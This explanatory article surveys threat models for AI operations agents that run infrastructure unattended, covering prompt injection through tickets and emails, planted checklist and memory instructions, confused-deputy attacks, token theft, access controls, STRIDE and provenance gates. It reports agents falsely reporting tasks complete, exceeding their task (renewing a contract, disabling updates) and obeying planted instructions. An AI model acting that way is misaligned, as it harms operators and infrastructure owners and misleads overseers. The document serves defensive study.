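# Cybersecurity of AI-operated infrastructure: threat models for automation that runs with nobody present

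## AI-operated infrastructure and what changes when nobody is present

AI-operated infrastructure is a computing, network or industrial system in which an AI system chooses and carries out operating actions. That AI system, called an operations agent, is a language model connected to software tools, login credentials, a memory and a schedule. Depending on its tools, it can restart servers, edit network settings, answer alarms or adjust cooling and other equipment. Faults can happen at any hour, so some of this work takes place while the people responsible are asleep. Unattended operation means that the agent runs while no person watches or approves its actions as they happen.

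People wanted to automate IT operations before language models existed. The research firm Gartner introduced the term AIOps, for artificial intelligence in IT operations, in 2016. According to a survey by Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), the earlier machine-learning tools each did one task, and for repairs they mostly just sorted incidents or suggested a fix. A language model can read a log, a manual and a user's complaint, and then write a command that changes the system.

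That last ability makes such a system a security problem. A threat model describes what needs protection, who or what could harm it and how, and what the defender assumes is trustworthy. For an operations agent, the harm can come from an attacker who steers the agent, a compromise of the agent itself, or a damaging action that nobody induced. Engineers and researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would rely on ordinary access controls, while others would check every action outside the model, treat the agent as a possible insider threat, or require human approval backed by separate safety equipment.

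### The agent's loop

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, describes a typical case in which a service slows down just after a routine software release. The agent needs a trigger, such as an alarm, a timer or a new ticket (a written request or fault report). Much of what it then reads is telemetry, the data from which an operator learns the state of a system. Telemetry includes metrics (measurements such as processor load), logs (records of events) and traces (which follow one request through the services that handle it). The agent also reads text that people wrote, including the ticket, the record of recent changes, and runbooks, which are written procedures for known faults. For the slow service, it would look up what the release changed and run a few queries to distinguish between likely causes.

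The model receives all of this as text, along with the operator's standing instructions. It writes a plan and a first tool call, which is a structured request such as "show the errors of the last ten minutes" or "switch the new feature off". Ordinary software outside the model runs the command under the agent's credentials and adds the result to the model's input, and the model plans the next step from there. The cycle repeats until the fault clears, the agent hands the case to a person, or it reaches a limit on time or tool calls. The agent may then save a note to its memory for a later session.

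Bilal and colleagues express the loop as a control problem in which part of the state stays hidden:

xₜ₊₁ ~ P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ),  oₜ ~ O(oₜ | xₜ),  aₜ ∈ Aₖ

Here xₜ is the system's true state at step t, oₜ is what the tools show of that state, and aₜ is the agent's action. The next state depends on the current state and the action. The set Aₖ represents the agent's level of authority, which consists of the tools it has for reading, the tools it has for making changes, and the action gates that apply to it. An action gate is a check outside the model that allows or refuses an action before it takes effect.

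The middle expression matters most for security because the agent never has x and acts only on o. Anyone who can write into o, by filing a ticket or causing a line to appear in a log, has some influence over a.

### How much authority agents hold in late 2026

Vendors use "autonomous" for different arrangements. In one, the agent recommends a fix and a person carries it out. In another, the agent prepares a change and executes it after a person approves it. An action is unattended only when nobody sees the change before it takes effect.

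Bilal and colleagues sort systems into four levels. The lowest is a read-only copilot that finds and summarises evidence. Next come an analyst that runs its own diagnostic queries, a planner-executor that proposes changes and may apply a limited set of them, and a closed-loop controller that detects, repairs and checks continuously. The levels describe a system's tools and safeguards more than its working hours, so the same planner-executor can require human approval at noon and run without it at night if its owner has configured it that way.

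The survey found little published evidence on the most autonomous systems. Of its 185 works, 13 evaluate an actual operational system: one copilot, seven analysts and five planner-executors. Four of the five planner-executors carried out changes within set bounds, mostly in testbeds and other controlled settings. None of the 13 works tested the full sequence of proposing a change, independently verifying it, executing it and rolling back to the earlier configuration. The survey also found no closed-loop controller with broad authority and independent assurance. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that companies run systems they never describe publicly, so these counts may understate what is in use.

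Going by their makers' descriptions, most commercial cloud products sit on the lower and middle rungs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) released AWS Ops Agent, the successor to its DevOps Agent, at its re:Invent conference in December 2026. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), an AWS vice president said that it can review changes before they go live and help investigate and resolve issues. Helping to resolve an issue can mean drafting a repair or applying one, so this description alone does not establish that the agent acts unattended. New Relic (2026), which sells monitoring software, connected its own agents to DevOps Agent so that the two can "autonomously investigate incidents together". In that phrase, "autonomously" applies to investigation, which involves reading data rather than changing systems.

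Delta Air Lines said at the same conference that all its agents currently work under human supervision. MarketBeat reports that the airline built a switch to cut off an agent's traffic within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold.

Bilal and colleagues describe Confucius, a multi-agent system that manages networks through existing tools and ties critical operations to validation steps. They count it as production-facing evidence. OFCnetLLM, an early prototype, monitored the live network of the OFC conference.

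It is still easy to give agents greater authority. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents around the clock on isolated virtual machines, with unrestricted command-line access and, in some cases, administrator rights. They used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to memory, tools, a scheduler and messaging channels. Anyone with a rented server can build the same setup. The study was a laboratory exercise in breaking agents, and it did not measure how many companies give agents such rights over real infrastructure.

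### Industrial systems and the Purdue levels

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and cooling systems. NIST, the US standards institute, lists building management systems as an example, so a data centre's cooling plant counts as OT even though its servers are ordinary IT.

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the equipment up to the company's office network. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), by nine cybersecurity and law-enforcement agencies from seven countries, maps examples of AI use to those levels.

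| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Source of data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process automatically | Lightweight predictive models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and holding a safe state |
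| 2: local supervisory | Control-room software for one process or production line | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, databases of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents for workflows, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

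The list mixes established uses with potential ones and names no plants or products. In it, predictive models, which turn readings into forecasts or classifications, typically work on levels 0 to 3, while language models typically work on levels 4 and 5, possibly on data the site has exported from its OT network.

A level 1 controller does not wait for a person to approve each output, so industry already has unattended AI of a narrow kind, with a fixed task and a safe state to fall back on, such as a closed valve. False readings can mislead such a model, but nobody can persuade it to take on a new task. A language model on level 4 accepts instructions in plain language, but it normally sits several network layers away from the valve. If it has a tool that writes to level 2, those layers no longer separate it from the valve, wherever the model runs. The agencies advise owners to limit such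 active control unless a human is in the loop.

### Threat modelling for an agent

A threat model begins with assets, the things worth protecting. For an operations agent, these include the services and machines it runs, as well as its credentials, memory and tools. The model then covers the adversaries and the access each already has. A customer who can file a ticket is a very different adversary from an intruder with a password for the control network.

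A trust boundary is a point in a system where data or commands must be checked before anything relies on them. Bilal and colleagues place the decisive boundary where a proposal becomes an executed action, though there is an earlier one where outside material enters the model's input. They class signed configuration baselines and written policy as authoritative, tickets and runbooks as advisory, and chat messages and log lines that users can influence as untrusted. Under their rule, untrusted material may suggest a hypothesis but must not drive a change without an independent check. Material can also go out of date, as when someone changes the system that a runbook describes.

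The last part is the list of assumptions, which unattended operation can make false even if the software stays the same. For example, the assumption that somebody would see an alarm may no longer be true at two in the morning.

In prompt injection, an attacker places text in material that a model reads so that the model treats the text as an instruction. This works because the model receives the operator's instructions and outside data in one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which is which. An attacker may be able to instruct an agent through a sentence in a ticket, a web page or an error message, without breaking into the agent itself.

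The effect of an instruction in a ticket depends on the agent's own permissions. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Suppose the author of a ticket cannot restart a database but the agent can. If the agent restarts it because of an instruction in the ticket, the database receives a valid credential and a permitted command. A control that checks only whether the agent may restart the database will allow the restart.

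*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) classifies such attacks by the part of the agent they target. Hidden commands enter through perception, manipulation of the reasoning targets the planner, poisoned entries are stored in memory, and confused-deputy attacks exploit the tools. The paper also describes unsafe chains, in which every step looks harmless but the combination causes harm. Checks on single commands can miss them.

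Persistent state can change when an attack takes effect. It includes whatever an agent keeps from one session to the next, such as memory files, saved skills and scheduled tasks. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied kept their long-term memory, daily logs and operating instructions in plain text files, all of which they could edit. Commercial tools have begun to share such state among users. AWS's Shared Kiro Crew gives a team of developers a common set of agents with the same memory, skills and schedules, and MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* (2026) reports that one developer's correction can become a skill for everyone. A malicious correction could presumably spread the same way.

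When an agent has persistent state, an attack can happen in two stages. In the first, planting, the attacker gets an instruction stored in the agent's files. In the second, triggering, the agent acts on that instruction, perhaps hours after the attacker has gone. Researchers have run experiments to measure how often this succeeds.

### The scheduled wake-up

An agent that works at night needs something to start it. In OpenClaw, a framework used mainly as a personal assistant for inboxes and calendars, this mechanism is called a heartbeat. OpenClaw's makers document the heartbeat in unusual detail, and the design also carries over to servers.

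By default, a timer starts the agent every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login, day and night unless the owner sets active hours. The standard prompt tells the model to read a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and not revive old tasks from earlier chats. If the file does not exist, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. The agent can edit the checklist when someone asks it to, and the documentation includes a suggested line that would have it replace a stale list without being asked. This makes the file a convenient place for an attacker to plant instructions.

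By default, the run also takes place in the agent's main session, which includes the earlier conversation. An instruction received in the evening can therefore still be in the model's context at three in the morning, even if nobody saved it to a file. Owners can choose a fresh session for each run, which the documentation recommends mainly because it costs less.

When nothing needs attention, the model gives a fixed "nothing to report" reply. OpenClaw suppresses this reply, along with up to 300 characters of other text in the same message. The suppression is sensible because few people want 48 messages a day saying all is well. Messages to outside channels such as WhatsApp are off until the owner picks a destination.

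But an owner who hears nothing can conclude very little. All may be well, the timer may have failed, the software may have skipped the run because the agent was busy, an alert may have had no destination, or the agent may have been following somebody else's instruction and had nothing it counted as worth reporting. A sign-of-life signal, by contrast, is a regular message whose absence shows that a system or its monitor has stopped. OpenClaw can be set to show its acknowledgements, which would tell the first few cases apart. They would not expose an agent following somebody else's instruction, because it can send the "nothing to report" reply as easily as a healthy one.

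### What an operator on duty supplies

The first change when nobody is present is that failures can go unnoticed. In the two-week study by Shapira and colleagues, scheduled tasks often failed to run, partly because of bugs that a later version addressed. Most of the supposedly autonomous work still involved a person who spotted a failure, restarted a job or triggered a heartbeat by hand. In several cases, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the machine contradicted the report, and somebody had to check the machine to find this out.

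An operator can also veto an action, but only if they see it before it takes effect and have something to judge it by. Bilal and colleagues propose a bundle for this purpose: the exact change, the conditions it depends on, the checks already completed, a plan for a gradual rollout, the steps for undoing it, and pointers to the evidence. After a bad action, the operator can correct it by restoring the old settings or taking manual control. Time to detection runs from the first harmful action until someone or something notices it, and time to containment runs from then until it stops. With an empty control room, both can last until morning unless some other mechanism intervenes. Even for sites with operators, CISA warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

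Context is harder to replace with software. A technician knows that a contractor is working in the building, that one sensor has read high since Tuesday, or that the company never does maintenance in the last week of a quarter. Little of this is in the telemetry. An agent could get some of it by asking, if it could recognise when a situation was beyond its competence. Shapira and colleagues use a scale of autonomy from L0 to L5, on which an L3 system recognises such situations and hands control to a human. They placed their own agents at L2, which can carry out tasks but can't recognise when to hand over. Even an L3 system running at night needs someone available to take control.

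Presence gives someone the opportunity to do all this. It does not guarantee that a tired or distracted person will.

### A data centre at night

In this invented example, a company runs a small data centre with no staff on site and nobody on duty between 18:00 and 08:00. An operations agent manages the servers and the cooling. It runs every 30 minutes, reads the telemetry and any new tickets, and keeps a checklist and a file of notes. It can restart services, change configuration and adjust the cooling system's target temperatures. At night it needs no approval for any of these actions.

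At 18:00 a ticket about slow storage arrives from a customer's account. Further down is a paragraph written like a maintenance notice. It announces a sensor calibration at 03:00, with instructions for the agent to raise the set-point in one hall by several degrees at that time and treat the resulting temperature alarms as expected. The agent may ignore or flag the paragraph, or it may copy the instructions into its checklist as a scheduled job. If it copies them, the attacker has succeeded in planting the instructions. The agent then wakes seventeen times, from 18:30 to 02:30, and has nothing to report. At 03:00 it reads its checklist and raises the set-point.

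The assets are the servers, the customers' services, the cooling plant and the agent's own files. The adversary needed only the right to file a ticket, which was wrongly assumed to allow nothing more than making a request. The ticket's text crossed one boundary when it entered the model, another when the agent saved it, and a third when it became a command to the cooling controls. In Purdue terms, the text entered through the business network and led to a change at the supervisory level of an OT system. The agencies' list places no language model on that route.

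The same command could have had other causes. An intruder with access to the server could have edited the checklist directly, which would be a compromise of the agent itself. Or, with no attacker involved, a faulty sensor could have read too cold, and the agent could have raised the set-point to save power. In each case the cooling controller receives the same message at 03:00, under a valid credential, five hours before anyone is due at work.

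## The case for ordinary access controls

In all three versions of that night, the cooling controller accepts the agent's command because the agent's account has permission to change the set-point. Security engineers have long experience of limiting what an account can do. On the simplest view of unattended operation, an operations agent is a privileged service account, a login that belongs to a program and has more rights than an ordinary user's. Companies have let such accounts run backups, install patches and restart failed services overnight for decades, and have mainly asked which machines and files each one could reach.

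The argument carries over well to language models. Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore every malicious sentence in a ticket, but a cooling controller can reject commands from an account without cooling rights, whatever the ticket says. It rejects them whether they came from a deceived agent, a thief with the agent's password or a model that misread a sensor, and it does so even when nobody is present. On this view, a company can let the agent run unattended once it has given the agent its own identity, the fewest permissions the job needs (least privilege), an isolated place to run and credentials that expire quickly, and has set up backups and logs.

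### What the six agencies recommend

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives the fullest official account of these controls for agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) published it in May 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It calls AI systems "fundamentally IT systems" and advises organisations to manage them within their existing security frameworks.

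They sort the risks into five categories. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job needs. Design and configuration risks include permissions that a system checks only once, at start-up, so that an attacker can later exploit an approval that is out of date. Behaviour risks cover agents that pursue a goal in an unintended way, such as an agent told to maximise uptime that turns off security updates because they require reboots. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside components, which can spread a single fault through the whole system. Accountability risks concern the difficulty of working out afterwards which agent or step caused an outcome.

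Most of the recommendations would be familiar to anyone who has managed service accounts. Each agent has its own cryptographic keys, and the organisation refuses any key that is not in its registry of approved agents. The agent receives a credential that expires when the job ends, instead of a password that works for years. Somebody who copies the credential overnight therefore has little time to use it, although an automated attack may not need long. A central policy service also checks the agent's identity and permissions at every request.

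Isolation means running agents in separate segments, so that an intruder in one cannot easily move to the next, and denying agents write access to logs. Agents may not change their own privileges. The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of each agent, so that operators can return to one that behaved well. Ordinary backups let operators restore the data and settings that an agent changes.

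But ASD's ACSC and its partners do not consider these controls sufficient for every task. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access, especially to critical systems. They also say that a human should approve any high-impact action in advance, with the system's designers or operators deciding which actions need approval. Their examples include system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. For some repetitive work, the agencies suggest considering other solutions before agents, including dropping the task.

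Under this advice, if nobody can approve an action before 08:00, an agent in an unstaffed data centre must wait until then to take it. It could still gather evidence overnight and draft a repair for the morning. But restarting a server probably counts as a system reset, and the company wants the agent largely for such repairs. The agencies also want an agent to stop and escalate to a human reviewer when it is uncertain, which helps only if a reviewer is available.

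The guidance is expert advice, and its scenarios are hypothetical. The agencies write that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate agent security. They agree with proponents of ordinary access controls about which controls to use, but reject the idea that those controls make human approval unnecessary.

### The threats of delegated action

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives a more theoretical reason for leaving the model's behaviour out of the threat model. It argues that the threats that matter come from delegated action, meaning what an agent does with authority somebody else gave it, and that the model's accuracy and intentions are a separate problem. Once the agent can change a company's records, the defender needs to know what it may do, in what sequence and on whose behalf.

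Tallam lists seven such threats:

- Prompt injection reaches the agent through a document or a tool's output.
- Permitted calls form an unsafe chain, as when an agent reads a confidential file and then emails an outsider.
- A connector opens a whole mailbox for a task that concerns one conversation.
- The agent gets round an approval rule by reaching the same effect through an action the rule does not name.
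- An agent exercises more authority than the chain of people and agents above it should confer.
- The logs are too poor for anyone to reconstruct what happened.
- Individually authorised changes turn a business process into one that nobody authorised.

The main defence limits authority as it passes down a chain. Suppose a person gives a task to a planning agent, which gives part of it to a second agent that runs the tools. Each member of the chain, numbered from 0 to n, has a set of capabilities Kᵢ. A capability specifies a resource, an operation, constraints on that operation and a lifetime τ. Tallam's rules are:

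Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ,  τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ,  K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

The first rule prevents anyone from passing on a permission they do not hold, and the second prevents a delegated permission from outlasting the original. The last agent can therefore use only K*, the set of unexpired permissions that every member of the chain holds.

On the example night, the outcome depends on who is at the head of the chain. If the system treats the customer as the originator of the request, K₀ contains no cooling permission, so neither does K*, and the command at 03:00 fails. This is a sound defence against the confused deputy. But the company's own timer started the agent, which then read its own checklist, so a system may record the company as the originator. It will then find the cooling permission at every link and allow the command. The customer dropped out of the chain when the agent copied the ticket's instruction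 into the checklist. To catch this, the system would need provenance, a record of which sources contributed to the checklist entry.

Tallam does not believe that existing access-control software can handle these threats alone. A standard policy engine checks one request from one account, without regard to earlier requests, and either allows or refuses it. The proposed architecture adds a decision layer, the "reasoning plane", above the four security planes that companies already run, which protect the network, identities, endpoints (the machines where software runs) and data. The reasoning plane has access to the agent's plan, the chain of delegation and the session history. It can allow or refuse an action, pause it, send it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the command, defer the action or roll it back. The other four planes carry out the decision. By default, the action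 does not go ahead if a plane that must confirm it cannot do its part.

Tallam built the core of the decision layer and tested it with a simulated agent and simulated planes. In 5,000 random delegation chains, the software computed the correct permissions every time, and it rejected all 5,000 attempts to expand them. Decisions took roughly 5 to 15 microseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the 100 milliseconds or more that an agent's action usually takes.

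Tallam also tested the software's logs, which link each record to the previous one with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the record's contents. In each of 2,000 trials, Tallam deleted one record at random. The hash chain alone exposed 88.2% of the deletions. It missed those at the end of the log, where no later record refers to the missing one. Adding a periodic signed statement of the latest record raised detection to 100%. The end of the log matters a great deal at an unstaffed site, because an intruder who has just acted will want to erase the newest entry.

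The tests support the permission arithmetic and the log design, but they do not establish how well the architecture would stop attacks on a live agent. Tallam acknowledges that agent software always allows intervention when the agent commits to a tool call, but little of it does when the agent forms its plan. A company that installs the architecture today may therefore end up with something close to an ordinary policy engine.

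### STRIDE on the example night

To choose permissions sensibly, a defender needs a list of what could go wrong. A common way to draw one up is STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) presented it as a model for all Microsoft product teams to use at the design stage. The modeller draws a diagram of the system's parts and the data flowing between them, then checks each part and flow for the six threats.

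The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*. Many of the controls come from the six agencies' guidance.

| Threat | Definition | At the data centre | Ordinary control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Making false claims of identity | An intruder steals the agent's token and sends cooling commands in its name | A separate key for each agent, and fresh proof of identity before each privileged command |
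| Tampering | Changing data without authority | An intruder on the server edits the checklist | Restricted write access, and cryptographic integrity checks on task definitions |
| Repudiation | Performing an action and then denying it | Technicians share the agent's account, so nobody can establish who raised the set-point | One account for each person and agent, and logs that the agent cannot alter |
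| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | The agent pastes a password from a configuration file into its reply to the customer | No access to secrets that the task does not require, and limits on outgoing messages |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Heat forces servers to shut down, or a flood of tickets keeps the agent too busy to run its checks | A hard cap on the set-point, and a limit on tickets per customer |
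| Elevation of privilege | Manipulating a system to gain unauthorised privileges | A customer who may only file tickets gets the cooling changed through the agent | No cooling permission for an agent that reads tickets |

The false maintenance notice fits several rows because it leads to a change in the checklist, gives the customer control over the cooling and may end in a shutdown. Such overlap is normal. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* warns that the scheme is not a rigorous classification, since a successful elevation of privilege can lead to tampering.

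The modeller faces a bigger difficulty if they look only at the point where the ticket enters the agent. The customer's login is genuine, nobody altered the ticket on the way, and the customer was allowed to file it. A modeller could reasonably find nothing wrong unless they knew that the agent might treat the text as an instruction. The faulty sensor does not fit naturally into any row either, because it involves no attacker.

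*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, to the STRIDE threat model for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, poisoning of the agent's context or memory, unsafe use of tools and subversion of the model's reasoning. A modeller using this category has to ask whether an agent could treat a ticket as an instruction.

*STRIDE-AI* (2026) instead keeps the six categories and reinterprets them for machine learning. Tampering extends to contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking, or getting a model to ignore its restrictions. For the data centre, the older meaning of elevation of privilege is more useful, because the customer needs no jailbreak if the agent acts on a maintenance notice without verifying it.

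Bandara and colleagues also tried to automate the modelling. They trained several vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on about 1,200 synthetic system diagrams with labelled threats. In one example diagram, a model found only prompt injection before training, but also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use afterwards. The training curves suggested overfitting, in which a model partly memorises its examples. The published evaluation relies on those curves and on sample outputs, so it gives little idea of how many threats the tool would miss on a real system.

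The trained model's proposed fixes included cleaning the input and restricting access to the software interfaces that the agent calls, neither of which is new. A defender of ordinary access controls can accept the extra category and still argue that it mostly requires existing remedies.

### When an attacker compromises the agent itself

An attacker can compromise the agent by stealing its identity or changing one of its parts, and then use the repair permissions the company granted it for other purposes.

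The simplest attack is to steal a token, the digital key with which the agent proves its identity to other software. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that this is easier when an organisation leaves tokens unchanged, shares them among several agents or stores them carelessly. The thief can then send commands without going through the agent, and detection tools may miss these commands because they arrive under a trusted identity. If the agent must also prove its identity with a key that never leaves its own machine, a copied token alone is much less useful.

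Attackers can also get in through skills and plug-ins, by publishing a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one. A persuasive description makes agents more likely to choose the tool. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker compromises a tool in a procurement agent's workflow. The tool was rated low-risk, but the rating did not account for the agent's authority. Because the agent has broad access to financial systems, the attacker can modify contracts and approve payments, while the audit logs appear legitimate.

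A plug-in that was safe when the company installed it can become dangerous through an update. Some tools and agents load new packages while they run, and at night nobody is there to check them. The agencies recommend a list of approved tools and versions, and a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the components inside a product. The data centre could also hold all updates until working hours, but this would delay urgent security fixes.

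A tampered model is harder to deal with. The agencies recommend attestation, which requires an agent to prove cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code. That proof offers little protection if somebody corrupted the model before the company approved it. A company that rents a model over the internet also depends on the provider to report honestly what is running. Tallam places the integrity of the model outside the architecture's scope, arguing that the other planes will block a forbidden action whatever led the model to propose it. That is a fair argument about forbidden actions, but a corrupted model could still misuse every permission its account holds while nobody is watching.

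Experiments on agents cover these methods unevenly. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and examines 22 that carried out attacks and released material for others to inspect. The 22 concentrated on attacks through prompts, memory and tools, mostly against single agents. Threats that persist or develop over a long period received less attention, and the review lists supply-chain risks among its open research questions. Baek and colleagues caution that these findings describe only the studies they selected. Even so, the case for access controls against a corrupted update or model rests more on reasoning about permissions than on trials with working operations agents.

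### The same night with access controls in place

An engineer who took this view would redesign the data centre's automation before leaving it unattended. One agent would read tickets and have no tool for controlling the cooling. A second would run the cooling under a separate account and read only the sensors and a checklist signed by a member of staff. Its credential would last for one run and allow set-points only within a narrow band, such as 22 to 25 °C. The surrounding software would send logs to a machine that neither agent could alter, and a backup would hold the previous day's configuration.

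Both of these defences work even if nobody recognises the attack. Even if the ticket agent believes the false maintenance notice it reads at 18:00 and schedules a job for 03:00, it has no permission to change the set-point, so the hall stays cool. A thief who copies the cooling agent's credential during the midnight run can't use it after 00:30, because it has expired by then.

However, this separation will cause the cooling agent to miss some real faults, because a complaint about slow storage may be the first sign that a hall is overheating. If the company lets the agent read tickets to catch these faults, the attacker can use them to deceive it again. Short-lived credentials hinder a thief, but they do not help when the agent itself is deceived, because it obtains a fresh credential each time it wakes and its 03:00 command therefore arrives with a valid one. The band then provides most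 of the protection by stopping the set-point at 25 °C. A faulty sensor could lead the agent to the same limit without any attacker. If the band were too wide for that hall, the backup could restore the old setting, but it could not repair a disk that heat had damaged.

ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate the limit of access controls with an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Least privilege would remove the agent's right to delete logs, but it would still need the right to install patches, including bad ones. Tallam accepts that an agent will keep taking poor actions if its model proposes them and they are authorised. In the data centre, an agent allowed to restart a storage server to clear a fault can also restart it in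 the middle of a customer's backup.

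## The case for checking every action outside the model

Access controls don't establish who originated a permitted action. Supporters of action gates think this gap matters more than any problem permissions can fix, because a deceived agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. Each action therefore has to be checked, and when nobody is present, software must do the checking. The model is unreliable for this because the text that led it to propose an action can also lead it to approve that action. Supporters want ordinary code outside the model to decide, using a record of where the proposal came from.

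An agent can exceed its task even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. It tries to renew the subscription so that it can keep working. The company may allow a payment of that amount to that vendor, but renewing also means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for any new commitment. It also advises companies to prevent untrusted material from authorising a consequential action by itself.

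### From an emailed tip to a scheduled job

*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) traces an attack of this kind through the source code of OpenClaw, the agent framework with the heartbeat. OpenClaw lets only the owner create scheduled jobs, so the attacker needs the owner's unwitting help.

The attacker sends an email with a friendly tip about a "daily health-check", including a web address that the attacker controls. The agent summarises the email in a memory note that includes the address. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from that email. The agent retrieves the note and creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address.

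OpenClaw accepts the job because the owner did ask for it. The owner can see that the agent used the scheduling tool, but not that a stranger supplied the address. OpenClaw has an approval step for shell commands, but it doesn't cover the scheduler or check where the data in a command came from.

OpenClaw also puts markers around outside content and adds a security warning for the model. Maloyan and Namiot gave a model the warning, the marked note and the owner's request. In 19 of 20 attempts, the model wrote a valid job containing the attacker's address, and in the remaining attempt it returned an empty object. A two-stage version of the test produced the attacker's outcome in 7 of 10 attempts. The samples are small and the model is unnamed, so the rates may not carry over to other agents, but the results show that a model can do what an attacker wants despite a clear warning.

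Other studies support this. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tested planted memories on similar agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the attacks succeeded in more than half of the trials in every setting, including those where a schedule triggered the agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks bypassed a combination of two model-based defences every time, and 12 other defences with similar ease.

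### How the provenance gate decides

Maloyan and Namiot's gate starts with the software that receives a message, which attaches a source tag recording the channel, the person or account that sent it, and the device. The owner decides which pairs of person and device to trust. Trusting a whole channel would be too permissive, because strangers can write to the same inbox as colleagues.

Everything the model can read counts as an artifact, including emails, memory notes, skills, tool results and the system prompt. When the agent makes a new artifact from old ones, the gate combines their sources:

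Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ))

Here b₁ to bₙ are the inputs, and f is whatever the agent did with them, such as writing a summary. For each input, τ(bᵢ) denotes the tags it received on arrival, and Π(bᵢ) is the set of all sources that contributed to it. The formula only adds sources, so a summary of a stranger's email still carries the stranger's tag, as does a summary of that summary.

The gate also treats the model's own output as an artifact. Otherwise, an attacker's address would appear to come from the model as soon as the model typed it into a command. The gate assumes that everything in the model's context since the start of the session may have influenced the command, so after the model reads one email from a stranger, the gate marks every later action in that session as possibly influenced by it.

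The gate applies to a closed set of consequential actions. An action belongs to the set if its effect leaves the agent's process, lasts beyond the session, or changes something another party will later read. Examples include sending a message, writing a file outside a scratch area, installing a skill and changing the schedule. The gate refuses any action outside the set that would change the system's state.

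For an action α, the rule is:

Allow(α) ⇔ kind(α) ∈ C ∧ wf(α) ∧ (Π_α ⊆ T ∨ attest(α))

C is the closed set, T is the set of trusted sources, and Π_α is the set of all sources behind action α. The condition wf(α) requires that the gate can identify every input and its origin. If any source is untrusted, the action needs the owner's approval, attest(α).

The owner's approval covers one exact action. The gate computes a cryptographic hash from the kind of action, its inputs, its arguments, its target and the device it will run under. Changing one character of a web address produces a different hash. The owner approves the hash on a separate device that the model cannot use to send approvals. Each approval expires and works only once, so an attacker cannot reuse it for an identical job the next day.

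In the health-check example, the gate refuses when the agent tries to create the scheduled job, because the job's sources include the email's untrusted sender as well as the trusted owner. The owner can override the refusal, but only after seeing the full action, including the address, on the other device. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that somebody may still approve a malicious job if its details look harmless.

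### What the proof assumes

Maloyan and Namiot prove a soundness theorem for the gate. Every action it lets through either has only trusted sources or carries a fresh approval, from a trusted person, for that exact action. The proof needs seven assumptions:

- Every read or write of an artifact passes through one of ten checkpoints in the software.
- The receiving software sets source tags from an authenticated identity, and the model cannot edit them.
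- The software can list everything that contributed to an action, and refuses the action if it cannot.
- Approvals arrive only over a hardware-protected channel that the model cannot write to.
- Each approval carries unforgeable proof of who issued it.
- A permanent record stops anyone from using an approval twice.
- Nobody can find two different actions with the same digest, and the software always encodes an action in the same way.

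A real system could easily break the first assumption. A skill that calls the operating system directly bypasses the gate, so Maloyan and Namiot require a sandbox around the whole agent.

The code published with *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* includes 42 tests, 13 of which only confirm that particular lines exist in OpenClaw's source. A small adapter connects five of the ten checkpoints to a stand-in for OpenClaw's scheduler, where it refuses the attacker's job and admits one that comes only from the owner. The paper presents a design and leaves the evaluation of attack success for later. The plan calls for at least 200 runs per condition, plus 50 harmless tasks to measure how much useful work the gate prevents. The abstract of the journal version still lists the evaluation as follow-on work.

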